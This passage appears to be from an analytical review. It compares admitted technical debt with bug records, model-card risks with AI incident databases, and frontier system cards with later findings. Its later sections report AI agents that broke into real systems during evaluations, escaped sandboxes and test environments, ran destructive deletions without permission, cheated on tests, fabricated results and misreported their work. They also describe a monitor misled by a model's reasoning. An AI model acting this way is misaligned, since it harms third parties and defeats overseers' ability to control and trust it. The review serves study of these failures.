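Wehaibi and colleagues compared the share of bug fixes in files with and without admitted debt and concluded that there was no clear trend. The differences were statistically significant in all five projects, but not in the same direction. Files with admissions had a clearly higher share of bug fixes in Chromium and a clearly lower share in Hadoop and Cassandra.

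The share of bug fixes rose after the admission in all five projects. The researchers acknowledge that this may simply reflect the files' age, since new files tend to receive new features and older files tend to receive repairs. A fair test would compare these files with files of the same age without admissions over the same period.

The results in the last two columns contradict what the researchers expected. Changes that touched a file with admissions were much less likely to introduce a bug, even though they were larger. The size difference is partly due to how the group was defined, and would appear even if developers scattered their admissions at random. A change qualified if at least one file it touched had an admission, so changes to many files were more likely to qualify by chance. If 10% of files have admissions, about the level in Chromium and Tomcat, a change to one random file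 has a 10% chance of qualifying, and a change to 20 random files has an 88% chance.

In *Evidence is All We Need*, Chowdhury, Kidwai and Asaduzzaman (2024) obtained a much clearer result by studying methods instead of files. Drawing on 774,051 Java methods from 49 projects, they compared methods whose first version contained admitted debt with methods that never contained any. They counted a method as buggy if a later bug-fix commit changed it.

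Developers often mix unrelated edits in one commit, so a bug-fix commit can change a method that had no bug. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore used three definitions of a bug fix. The loosest accepted any commit whose description contained a word such as "bug", "fix" or "issue". The other two required more specific wording and limited how many methods the commit could change, to five in one definition and to one in the other.

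| Definition of a bug fix | Methods with admissions that were buggy | Methods without | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 39.6% | 21.3% | 1.9 |
| Up to five methods changed | 3.5% | 1.1% | 3.2 |
| One method changed | 1.2% | 0.46% | 2.6 |

The ratio is well above 1 under every definition. Methods with admissions also changed more often in general, with more than 45% revised at least once, compared with 20% of the others.

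Later papers don't always report these studies correctly, so it is worth checking the originals. Wehaibi and colleagues found that changes to code with admissions were likely to introduce fewer bugs, but Chowdhury and colleagues cite them as finding more. Nakamura and colleagues say in their introduction that files with admissions tend to have more defects, but in their section on related work they correctly report no clear difference.

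### Why files and methods give different answers

Chowdhury and colleagues attribute the earlier unclear results to the unit of analysis. A file can contain dozens of methods, and an admission in one has little bearing on the rest. If a file has 20 methods, one with an admission, and the loose figures in the table apply, on average 22.2% of its methods would be buggy, compared with 21.3% in a file with no admissions. A near doubling between methods would therefore appear as a difference of less than one percentage point between files.

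This kind of dilution may also have affected a study of file quality by Bavota and Russo. Chowdhury and colleagues report that the study covered 159 projects and found no correlation between admitted debt and code quality, measured by readability, complexity and how strongly parts of the code depend on each other.

In Hadoop and Cassandra, files with admissions had a markedly lower share of bug fixes than files without them. Dilution can't explain this reversal, though it can explain why a difference disappears. The choice of projects doesn't explain it either, since Chowdhury and colleagues' 49 projects included both.

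A more likely reason is that the two studies measured different things. Wehaibi and colleagues divided a file's bug fixes by all its changes. By that measure, a file with an admission and 10 bug fixes in 50 changes would have a share of 20%, while a file without an admission and 3 bug fixes in 10 changes would have a share of 30%, even though the file with the admission had more than three times as many fixes. Chowdhury and colleagues asked only whether a method had ever been part of a bug fix, so a method that developers changed often had more chances to be counted.

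Under the study's loose definition, methods with admitted debt were 1.9 times as likely to have had a bug fix, but they were also more than twice as likely to have been revised at all. They may have had more bug fixes simply because they were revised more often. The two stricter definitions give ratios of 3.2 and 2.6, which are harder to explain this way.

The studies also sorted code into groups differently. Wehaibi and colleagues used Potdar and Shihab's list of phrases, which misses most admissions. They applied it to the latest release but counted bug fixes over the whole history. Their group without admissions must therefore include some files whose admissions the list missed and some whose admissions developers had already deleted. Both errors make the groups more alike. Chowdhury and colleagues excluded methods that had ever had an admission from their group without admissions, although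 their detector also makes mistakes.

Differences in method length are the biggest problem for the method-level result. Of the methods with admissions, 60% had more than ten lines of code, compared with 20% of the others. A longer method has more places for both bugs and comments. Chowdhury and colleagues report these differences but don't compare bug rates among methods of equal length.

Method length alone could explain the loose figures of 39.6% and 21.3%. In a rough calculation that splits methods at ten lines and assumes admissions make no difference, about 58% of long methods and 12% of short ones would have to be buggy to produce those figures. That gap is large but believable, because some long methods have many times as many lines as a typical short one.

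By the same calculation, length can't explain the whole difference for commits that changed up to five methods. Even if short methods never had a bug, the difference in length could produce a ratio of at most 3, and the actual ratio is 3.2. For commits that changed one method, length is a sufficient explanation only if long methods are about 20 times as likely as short ones to be buggy. Dividing methods into narrower length groups could explain more, because the longest methods may be especially likely to have admissions. However, the researchers measured length in the latest version, and fixes may have made some methods longer. Length could therefore account for the whole difference under the loose definition, but probably not under the other two.

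Complexity can't yet be treated as an explanation separate from length. Methods with admissions did worse on all 14 of Chowdhury and colleagues' measures, including the number of possible paths through the code and how deeply its blocks are nested, but long methods tend to do worse on these measures too. Separating the effects would require comparing methods of similar length, complexity and age that differ only in whether they have an admission.

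Methods with admitted debt get more bug fixes, so they are a sensible place for a tester to start, and the cause may not matter much for that purpose. But if length explains most of the pattern, the tester could do nearly as well by sorting methods by length and ignoring the comments.

These ratios also don't measure co-location alone. Co-location concerns only unadmitted deficiencies, and the ratios don't separate repairs of admitted problems from discoveries of other bugs. For example, if someone fixes the problem described in the comment "FIXME: fails on empty input", the fix confirms the admission but doesn't reveal another problem nearby.

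### Whether tests reach the admitted code

Bug records also depend on how hard people look for bugs. If developers tested code with admitted debt more thoroughly than other code, they would find more of its bugs, and it would seem worse than it was.

In *Is Self-Admitted Technical Debt Tested?*, Yoshimoto, Horikawa and colleagues (2026) checked whether tests run the code described in 784 admissions of technical debt across eight Java projects. They replaced each comment with a line of code that leaves a trace when it runs, moving the line where necessary to the code the comment was about. They then ran each project's full set of tests, which reached 476 of the 784 places (60.7%).

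Hibernate, which connects Java programs to databases, dominates that average. It supplied 528 of the admissions, and its tests reached 70.8% of them. In the other seven projects combined, the tests reached only 102 of 256, or 40%.

Yoshimoto and colleagues compared these figures with each project's branch coverage, the share of the alternative paths through the code that its tests follow.

| Project | Admissions analysed | Reached by tests | Branch coverage of the project |
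|---|---|---|---|
| Commons IO | 22 | 95.5% | 85.7% |
| Hibernate | 528 | 70.8% | 58.5% |
| Storm | 43 | 25.6% | 11.9% |
| Spoon | 25 | 52.0% | 55.8% |
| Dubbo | 11 | 45.5% | 53.7% |
| JFreeChart | 60 | 40.0% | 46.9% |
| Maven | 69 | 30.4% | 32.0% |
| Commons Lang | 26 | 26.9% | 92.9% |

The researchers describe the first three projects as taking extra care over admitted debt. The comparison slightly favours that reading, because a test can reach a line without following every path around it. In the next four projects, tests reached code with admissions about as often as other code, or slightly less often. Extra testing therefore does not generally explain why methods with admissions have more recorded bugs, although it could contribute in projects like Hibernate.

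The striking gap in Commons Lang, a library of basic Java tools, came from 18 identical comments in one file. In them, a developer suggested that certain checking methods should return a value when a check succeeds. The project's tests confirmed that the checks failed when they should, but never ran the code for a successful check. Overall test coverage was 92.9%, and that figure alone could not reveal that the tests had missed code a developer had marked 18 times.

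A passing test suite is weak evidence that an admission is inaccurate. Tests never ran the code beside 308 of the 784 admissions, so they could neither confirm nor rule out the faults described there. Even when a test did run the code, it may not have tried the situation that worried the developer.

Developers seldom add tests for the affected code when they remove an admission of debt. Yoshimoto and colleagues examined 5,175 removals and found that 649 happened in a commit that also added tests. After reading these cases, they judged that only 174 (3.4% of all removals) came with a test aimed at the code in question.

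The added tests had no visible effect on later bugs. Within 30 days, bugs appeared in the same method after 1.7% of removals with targeted tests and 1.9% of those without. With no time limit, the figures were 6.3% and 4.4%. Developers may write tests mainly for the hardest repairs, which would make the tested group look worse. The difference could also be chance, since the tested group had 11 cases and would have had about eight at the other group's rate.

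## Comparing model-card risks with recorded harms

The largest comparison of model cards with outside evidence is much coarser than the studies of code comments, because it compares topics rather than individual faults. Rao and colleagues compared the 37,401 risk mentions they had extracted from Hugging Face cards with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems allegedly caused harm or came close to it. In January 2025 the database held 869 incidents, based on 4,406 media reports. They also included the MIT Risk Repository, which lists 967 risks that researchers had described in 43 frameworks.

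### Sorting risks and incidents into seven categories

The repository already had human labels in seven categories, so Rao and colleagues used the same categories for the cards and the incidents. They ran GPT-4o on each item three times and kept a label if it came up at least twice. These labels agreed with human ones 84% of the time on a sample of 50 card risks and 83% of the time on the repository's risks. Rao and colleagues report no similar check for the incidents.

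Some of the disagreements are matters of judgement, because each risk could have only one category even when several fit. For example, one risk in the repository is that AI-generated content can spread false information, discrimination and privacy leaks, which would fit three categories. A later manual review of the catalogue found less than 1% misclassified, probably because the reviewers accepted any label they could defend.

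| Category | Cards | Incidents | Cards minus incidents (points) | Rank in cards | Rank in incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | 27% | +17 | 1 | 1 |
| System failures | 37% | 24% | +13 | 2 | 2 |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% | −3 | 3 | 4 |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% | −18 | 4 | 3 |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% | −5 | 5 | 5 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 1.4% | 4% | −2.6 | 6 | 6 |
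| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 2% | −1.4 | 7 | 7 |

The paper gives the cards' share for socioeconomic harm only as "under 2%", and 1.4% is what the other six categories leave over.

Labelling errors on the cards can't fully explain the gap on malicious use. Even if 16% of the card labels were wrong, and all the wrong ones were misuse warnings put in other categories, malicious use would rise from 4% to about 20% of the card labels, still below its 22% share of the incidents.

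### Two ways to summarise the table

The total variation distance measures how far apart two sets of shares are. It is half the sum of the differences, ignoring their signs:

½ × (17 + 13 + 3 + 18 + 5 + 2.6 + 1.4) = ½ × 60 = 30 percentage points

For the cards to match the incidents, 30 of every 100 card mentions would have to move to another category. The researchers' list, the MIT repository, doesn't match the incidents closely either. By the shares Rao and colleagues report, at least 23 of every 100 of its risks would have to move, mainly because 18% are socioeconomic or environmental.

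Spearman's rank correlation compares only the order of the categories. It is 1 when two orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Here misinformation and malicious use swap places, each moving by one rank, and the other five stay put. The squared differences in rank add up to 2, so with seven categories:

1 − (6 × 2) ÷ (7 × (7² − 1)) = 1 − 12 ÷ 336 = 0.96

The rank correlation of 0.96 means that model cards and incident records put the risks in nearly the same order, but it doesn't measure the size of the gaps between them. Misuse could make up anything between 3% and 10% of card mentions and still rank fourth, and anything between 13% and 24% of incidents and still rank third. Its actual shares are 4% and 22%, a more than fivefold difference that barely affects the correlation.

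The 0.96 rank correlation is also sensitive to small changes in the incident counts, because the three largest categories are within five percentage points of each other. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a different program, built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, that sorts the same database into the same seven categories. The AI Incident Database publishes the program's results for 988 incidents. Malicious use comes first with 283 (29%), followed by system failures with 261 (26%) and discrimination with 219 (22%). The cards' rank correlation with these results is only 0.71 to 0.75, depending on the order of the two smallest categories, which the page doesn't list. The total variation distance is almost unchanged, at about 32 points.

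New incidents can't fully explain the change. Discrimination had about 235 cases among the original 869 and has fewer among the 988, so the two programs apparently sorted some of the same incidents differently. The distance is the safer of the two summaries, but neither shows which category is responsible, so readers need the table for that.

At most about one in six of the 9,668 cards with real risk content mention misuse. Misuse makes up 4% of the 37,401 mentions, which is about 1,500, or one each for about a sixth of the cards if none mentions it twice. The 4% share alone wouldn't show that cards leave misuse out, because it would be the same if every card contained one warning about misuse and 24 about other things. Some of the mentions also give little detail. Rao and colleagues cite "outputs realistic faces", from the card of a video generator, which hints at impersonation but doesn't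 specify who might misuse the faces or how.

### What incident reports leave out

The comparison so far has used recorded incidents as the standard, but they are a poor sample of harm. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw incident count combines how readily people report a harm, how widely they use the system, and how often each use goes wrong. If the news covers deepfake scams more readily than other harms, their share of recorded incidents will be too high.

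Databases built from news favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examines 1,331 incidents involving children, adds that slow harms such as emotional dependence rarely produce a reportable event. The 2% for overreliance is therefore probably too low, and the cards' 0.6% may fall further short of the true figure than the comparison with 2% suggests.

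The same bias affects the categories in which cards seem to warn too much. One developer in the catalogue admitted problems with texts longer than 128 tokens, a failure that may annoy users every day without ever appearing in a newspaper. The cards' figure for system failures is 37%, compared with 24% of incidents, but this difference is not evidence that developers exaggerate such failures.

What counts as one incident also varies. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that only some definitions include near misses, and that nobody has settled whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 12 matching entries for 2025. They estimated that these entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases,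 because a few described whole populations of users. A tally like Rao and colleagues' counts each entry once.

The record of harms also depends on who reports them. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, got its largest block of records from a single independent research site, and its maintainers note that companies with mature disclosure programmes become more visible. A developer that reports its own failures can therefore look worse than one that does not.

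The mix of incidents also changes quickly. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* attributes 35% of all incidents in a later version of the database to malicious actors, and 57% of those from 2025. The 35% is nearly nine times the cards' 4%, but Rao and colleagues downloaded the cards in July 2024, so it's unfair to fault the cards for missing a wave of fraud that came afterwards.

### Cards and incidents about different systems

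The two collections largely describe different systems. Language models make up 62% of the models on Hugging Face, while the MIT AI Risk Repository reports that video, voice and image generators now account for around half of incidents. A translation model's card need not mention deepfakes, so the two columns of the table would differ even if every card described its own model perfectly.

Many incidents involve systems that never had a card. Rao and colleagues give the example of a warehouse robot that burst a can of bear spray and injured workers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise found that many recorded harms involve AI built for a single purpose. Counting every card equally also distorts the comparison, because a model with millions of users is far more likely to end up in the news than one that a dozen people have downloaded.

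Developers also copy model cards, so the count includes more than ten mentions for every distinct risk. If 1,000 developers fine-tuned the same model and kept its card, with four warnings about bias, those warnings alone would make up more than a tenth of the total. Rao and colleagues defend counting repeats by arguing that several news reports can also describe the same harm. But the database groups all the reports on an event into one incident, which removes much of the repetition that remains in the card count.

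It's hard to tell how much the copying changes the category shares. The paper gives the same figures for the two largest categories, 44% and 37%, for the 2,863 distinct risks and for all the mentions. Either copying barely affects the shares, or the paper uses one set of figures for both. Copying certainly makes the paper's confidence intervals too narrow, because their formula treats every mention as independent.

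Even with clean data, agreement between categories would not show whether any particular model's card warned about the harms recorded for that model. Suppose one model's card warns only about bias, and criminals use the model for fraud. Another model's card warns only about fraud, and the model turns out to be biased. Cards and incidents both divide evenly between bias and fraud, so the total variation distance is zero, but coverage is also zero because neither card warned about its own model's harm.

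### Matching incidents one at a time

To measure coverage properly, a study would have to start from an incident, identify the model and check which risks its card listed at the time. Incident reports seldom include enough information to do this. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that reports give the exact model and system version and link to any model or system card. The researcher would also need an archived copy of the card from before the incident, since the developer may have added a warning afterwards.

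The coders would then have to judge whether a specific statement in the card describes what happened, ignoring generic caveats. As a control, they could also match each incident against the card of a similar model. If that card fits as often as the right one, the admissions are about AI in general.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared the risks listed in individual models' cards with recorded harms. Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues compared 7,902 individual Hugging Face projects and found that those with risk documentation were much more likely to document evaluations too, but this comparison did not include harms.

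The nearest substitute is *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), which matches incidents to companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Registered companies must describe risks that matter to investors in these filings. The study sorted incidents and filings into the 24 narrower types that make up the seven categories above. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed both before and after the event. In 852 of these (45%), a company involved had already disclosed that type of risk.

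Investors and users care about different things, so the 45% is not an estimate for model cards. The study is more useful for showing how much the answer depends on how broad the categories are. With 24 types, half of the incidents had no matching disclosure before or after. That share fell to 42% with the seven broad categories, and to 26% if any mention of harm from AI counted as a match. Even with 24 types, almost half of the valid matches relied on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole, so coverage would be far lower if such generic caveats didn't count.

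As a control, Allmendinger and colleagues also shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within a year and matched them to the disclosures again. The overall figure stayed at 45%, but that was nearly guaranteed, because a company's list of disclosed risks changes little within a year and shuffling only reorders the same risk types. Shuffling did change the figures for individual risk types. Companies had disclosed the risk type beforehand for 62% of system failures, against 54% after shuffling. For harms to society at large, such as disinformation, the figures were 1% and 29%. Which companies were involved therefore doesn't fully explain the omission of those harms.

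This method has little data on misuse, where the cards look weakest. Malicious use made up 43% of the 9,001 incidents the researchers started with, but only 8% of those they could match to filings. The records for 1,706 of the 3,828 misuse cases did not include the name of any company that had provided or deployed the system. A study of individual models would have to leave out even more misuse cases, because victims of deepfake scams rarely know which model made the video.

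## Checking a frontier system card against later findings

Matching a model's failures to its card is easier for frontier models than for most models on Hugging Face, because frontier developers date their cards and log later edits, and outside testers often name the models they tested. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and OpenAI's for GPT-5.6, both date from the summer of 2026. They are detailed enough to check and old enough for problems to have surfaced since.

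### A four-class procedure

The check has four steps:

1. Choose a card and fix its version and publication date.
2. Extract its admissions and code them, using the same six codes as for model cards.
3. Collect independent findings about the same model that became public after that date.
4. Compare each finding with the card and put it in one of four classes.

| Class | When it applies |
|---|---|
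| Specifically admitted | The developer described this failure and the conditions in which it occurs |
| Generic caveat only | The only passage that fits would also fit almost any other model |
| Tested and reported as good | The developer tested for this failure and published a reassuring result |
| Not tested or not mentioned | Nothing in the card bears on the failure |

Readers can prepare for a failure that the developer specifically admitted. Generic caveats and silence don't help them prepare, and a reassuring test result is worse because it gives them a reason not to check.

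Sometimes two passages in a system card apply to the same finding. For example, OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of the GPT-5.6 family, would misrepresent completed work in ordinary ChatGPT conversations about 30% less often than its predecessor. It also reported that Sol, working as a coding agent, had claimed to verify an equation it had never computed. The coder should use the passage whose conditions are closer to those of the finding.

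The check needs to specify which version of each card it uses, because both cards changed. In the executive summary of its card, Anthropic originally called the model's alignment risk (the risk that it acts in ways its developer did not intend) "low". Sixteen days after publication, the company corrected this to "very low" to match the body of the card. OpenAI announced a limited preview of its models on June 26 in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). The preview version of its card listed five most important things to know, and the July 9 version lists six.

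Findings need dates too, and an event can happen long before anyone notices it. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (published July 30, 2026), Anthropic disclosed that its models, including Mythos 5, had broken into the systems of three organisations. Mythos 5's break-in happened during a type of evaluation that Anthropic regularly runs before release, so the evidence was probably in the company's records when it published the card on June 9.

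### What the two companies admitted

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5 has extra safeguards and is open to everyone, while Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to vetted partners. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 would occasionally take reckless or destructive actions to reach goals users had set, somewhat more often than the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. The examples included interpreting users' permissions too broadly and, in test environments, probing the limits of sandboxes, which are meant to isolate a program from other systems.

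Automated monitoring of the company's internal traffic found that the model got around a restriction to achieve some version of the user's goal in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single responses). In another group, also below 0.01%, it treated instructions as permitting more than they did. For example, it took a user's request to publish one document as permission to overwrite a different file. The monitoring found no overtly malicious actions.

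OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) opens with six points, the first of which contains its main admission. GPT-5.6 was more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended, although OpenAI said that absolute rates remained low. To compare the models, OpenAI restarted both from the same points in its staff's real coding sessions, and an automated monitor graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. GPT-5.6 Sol more often reached level 3, which covers behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one session, a user had authorised it to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software). When it could not find them, it ran a destructive clean-up on three others without asking. OpenAI also reported "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results".

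These admissions are specific, but Anthropic also includes a generic caveat in its summary, writing that the general release of Fable 5 creates "new pathways from which harm could arise".

### What came to light afterwards

In September, Anthropic published a longer study, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which added a fourth incident. All four happened during exercises where a model had to find a hidden piece of text on a practice computer. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Three of the incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and an internal research model, so they aren't evidence for or against the Mythos 5 card.

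In the remaining incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository most programmers use to install Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Like other models in such evaluations, it was running without the safeguards Anthropic ships with released models.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that the internet they could reach was simulated. It revised that view in September, after researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, with edits that made it clearer that the systems were real. The model still mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models were reckless and that their reasoning was biased toward whatever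 conclusion let them continue. A coder who classified the incident in July would have recorded a configuration error and no fault in the model.

In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. It reported that every model it had checked, including GPT-5.6 Sol, sometimes tried to cheat in cybersecurity exercises, for instance by searching the internet for solutions. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI added that cheating had significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, another testing organisation.

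AISI reported a separate incident on August 4. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test that deliberately gave it internet access. Stanciuc's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (2026) reported that agents from both companies took unauthorised actions in AISI's tests, including an attempt to trick a person into running malicious code.

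The table shows both loose and strict matches between these findings and the two cards. A loose match requires only the same kind of behaviour, while a strict match also requires similar conditions and severity.

| Finding | Nearest admission | Loose match | Strict match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 broke into a real company's database during a test (Anthropic) | Occasional reckless or destructive actions; probing of sandbox limits in tests | Specifically admitted | Not mentioned |
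| Mythos 5 discounted evidence that the systems were real (Anthropic) | Treating instructions as permitting more than they did | Specifically admitted | Not tested |
| Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online (AISI) | Reading users' permissions too liberally | Specifically admitted | Unclear |
| GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in cybersecurity exercises (AISI) | Cheating on tasks during internal use | Specifically admitted | Specifically admitted |
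| GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes called its cheating acceptable when asked (AISI) | False claims to users about its work | Specifically admitted | Unclear |

The developers had admitted all five problems under the loose rule, but only one for certain and at most three under the strict rule.

Anthropic's statements support both readings of the first two rows. The company points out that it had described milder forms of both faults in earlier system cards, and does not regard the incidents as a new kind of misalignment. But it concedes that they were more severe than anything it had reported, and that its pre-release testing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". In its card for the next versions of the models, Anthropic cited "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures".

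The strict reading is more useful to someone deciding how much access to give Mythos 5, because "occasionally reckless" could also describe a model that now and then deletes the wrong file. The phrase would not have prepared a reader for a model that spent hours attacking strangers' systems.

Careful coders could disagree about the details that decide the two unclear cases. "A series of unauthorized actions" might be about as serious as the misread permissions in Anthropic's card, or much worse. Coders could count GPT-5.6 Sol's excuses for its cheating and its overstatement of its work as one fault (dishonest reporting) or as two.

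One passage in Anthropic's card nearly fits the class "tested and reported as good". It reports that the company's monitoring had found no overtly malicious actions, which could reasonably have reassured a reader. After the incidents, Anthropic ran a later monitoring system on the record of the Mythos 5 break-in. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the system to treat everything as simulated. If the earlier system had the same weakness, its clean result was poor evidence that no such actions had occurred.

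### Problems that the tests missed

OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy when the company updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in April 2025. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. In an account published that May, the company said that the results of its standard tests had looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update had liked it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

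This case belongs in the fourth class, "not tested", because none of OpenAI's many good results measured sycophancy. A finding counts as "tested and reported as good" only if the good result came from a test for the same failure.

Mythos 5 had gone through far more extensive testing. Anthropic's automated audit alone ran about 2,900 sessions based on about 1,450 written scenarios. But the company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the systems were real and also had no permitted solution. When it later recreated that situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

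That figure comes from a simulation, and Anthropic is cautious about how far it applies to the real world. Still, it suggests that the break-in was rare because the situation seldom arose. Anthropic's first search, which covered several models, found three incidents involving six runs in about 141,000 transcripts, or roughly one run in 23,500. If Anthropic had picked its 2,900 audit sessions at random from those transcripts, it would have had only about a 12% chance of including any of the six.

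An admission that a model does something "occasionally", or in fewer than 0.01% of completions, describes an average over the situations the developer examined. That average can hide a situation in which the model fails nearly every time.

Anthropic also tested the models on ordinary coding tasks outside cybersecurity. Mythos 5 tried to get out of its sandbox in 59% of runs, compared with 35% for Opus 4.8. This fits the card's statement that Mythos 5 was more reckless than Opus 4.8, though the gap is wider than most readers would expect from the card's phrase "somewhat higher".

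Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 contains a possible example of a problem "tested and reported as good". *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) notes that Anthropic reported pass rates near 100% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises, without checking whether the model had cheated. When Kouremetis tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, 37.1% of passes under normal instructions involved cheating. The average pass rate was 41.5%, or 26.1% when cheated passes did not count. These averages over many models don't establish how much of Opus 4.6's score came from cheating, if any. They do suggest that a nearly perfect score can be less reassuring than it looks, or less alarming if the skill is dangerous.

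### Gray Swan's cheating rates

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. The tracker includes a measure of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, with results for 20 models. The company keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of the 25 scenarios, in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

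| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The two cards cover none of these models, and one version's cheating rate can't be assumed to hold for another, so a rate measured on GPT-6.2 can't be used to check what OpenAI wrote about GPT-5.6. Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5, although the uncertainty range for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. AISI found no clear tendency for cheating to rise or fall as models become more capable, and thinks that how a developer trains a model matters a good deal.

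Even for the same model, comparing the two kinds of figures would take some care. It is tempting to set the 4.1% for Fable 5.2 beside the "fewer than 0.01%" in the card for its predecessor and conclude that somebody must be wrong. But Anthropic counted completions and Gray Swan counted runs, each of which can contain many completions. If every completion has a chance *p* of containing a violation, and these chances are independent, the share of runs with at least one violation is:

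1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

where *n* is the number of completions in a run. With *p* at 0.01%, a run of 200 completions has about a 2% chance of a violation, and a run of 1,000 has nearly a 10% chance. At about 420 completions the result is 4.1%, the same as Gray Swan's figure.

In practice, violations are not independent, because a model that has broken one rule in a session may well break another. Gray Swan also designed its scenarios to offer opportunities to cheat, but much of a company's internal traffic offers none. A card would be easier to check if the developer also reported the share of whole tasks that contained a violation.

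Gray Swan's independence has limits too. According to Faisal, the company pays for its public evaluations itself, under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic reported the best result yet on a Gray Swan test of resistance to hidden instructions. An outside test result that a developer publishes in its own card can't also serve as an independent finding about that card. AISI also contributed tests to both cards, so OpenAI may have known something about AISI's later findings before July 9.

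### Why five findings don't give a coverage rate

A coverage figure calculated from the table of findings would not mean much. It would be 100% by the loose rule and between 20% and 60% by the strict one.

The sample is very small. If the five findings were a random selection from everything wrong with the two models, five matches out of five would be compatible with true coverage as low as 48% at the 95% confidence level, and one match out of five with anything from 0.5% to 72%.

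The five findings are also far from a random sample. All of them concern agents that cheat or overstep their authority, which is what testers and reporters were looking for in the summer of 2026. None concerns medical advice, bias or mistakes in a less widely spoken language. Both companies had covered overstepping at length, so findings about it were likely to match something they had written.

Users report a different mix of problems than testers do. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts, none verified. An automated classifier labelled 43.4% as overeagerness and only 6.0% as reward hacking, the technical term for this kind of cheating. Basing a coverage rate on these reports instead of testers' findings would change what it mostly measures, from whether developers admit cheating to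 whether they admit overeagerness.

The count is partly arbitrary. The Mythos 5 break-in counts twice because it was split into two findings, recklessness and biased reasoning, while AISI's and METR's experiences with GPT-5.6 Sol share one row. Giving METR its own row would have raised the strict figure without adding new information about the model.

As with bug records, the count depends on how hard people search. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. A testing organisation's list can also be selective. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 18 incidents from capability evaluations but leaves out some of the cheating attempts the evaluators found.

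Testers don't catch everything either. AISI treats its cheating figures as lower bounds because its monitor may miss cases, and NIST, the US standards agency, gives a similar warning about its tool for reviewing transcripts.

Some serious incidents can't be included in the calculation. Faisal reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents were involved in a July incident in which agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, but does not name the models.

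These cases are better evidence of how a card can fail than of how often cards fail. However the cases were selected, the break-in alone shows that a developer can correctly describe the type of fault and still leave readers badly unprepared for its severity.

### Why a longer list need not mean a worse model

Anthropic's alignment assessment for Mythos 5 is about 120 pages long, while the alignment section of OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 is about 17, with some further tests elsewhere. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews new system cards on his blog, wrote in *GPT-5.6: The System Card* (2026) that OpenAI's card lacked the alignment work he would expect for an Anthropic model. The card still contained enough information for him to notice that Sol tended to override users' restrictions and to lie.

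The number of limitations in a card depends on three things:

Listed limitations = deficiencies × share found × share published

Suppose one model has 40 deficiencies, and its developer finds 75% of them and publishes 80% of those, so its card lists 24. Another model has 100 deficiencies, but its developer finds only 20% of them and also publishes 80% of those, so its card lists 16. A reader who chose the model with fewer listed entries would pick the second, which has two and a half times as many deficiencies.

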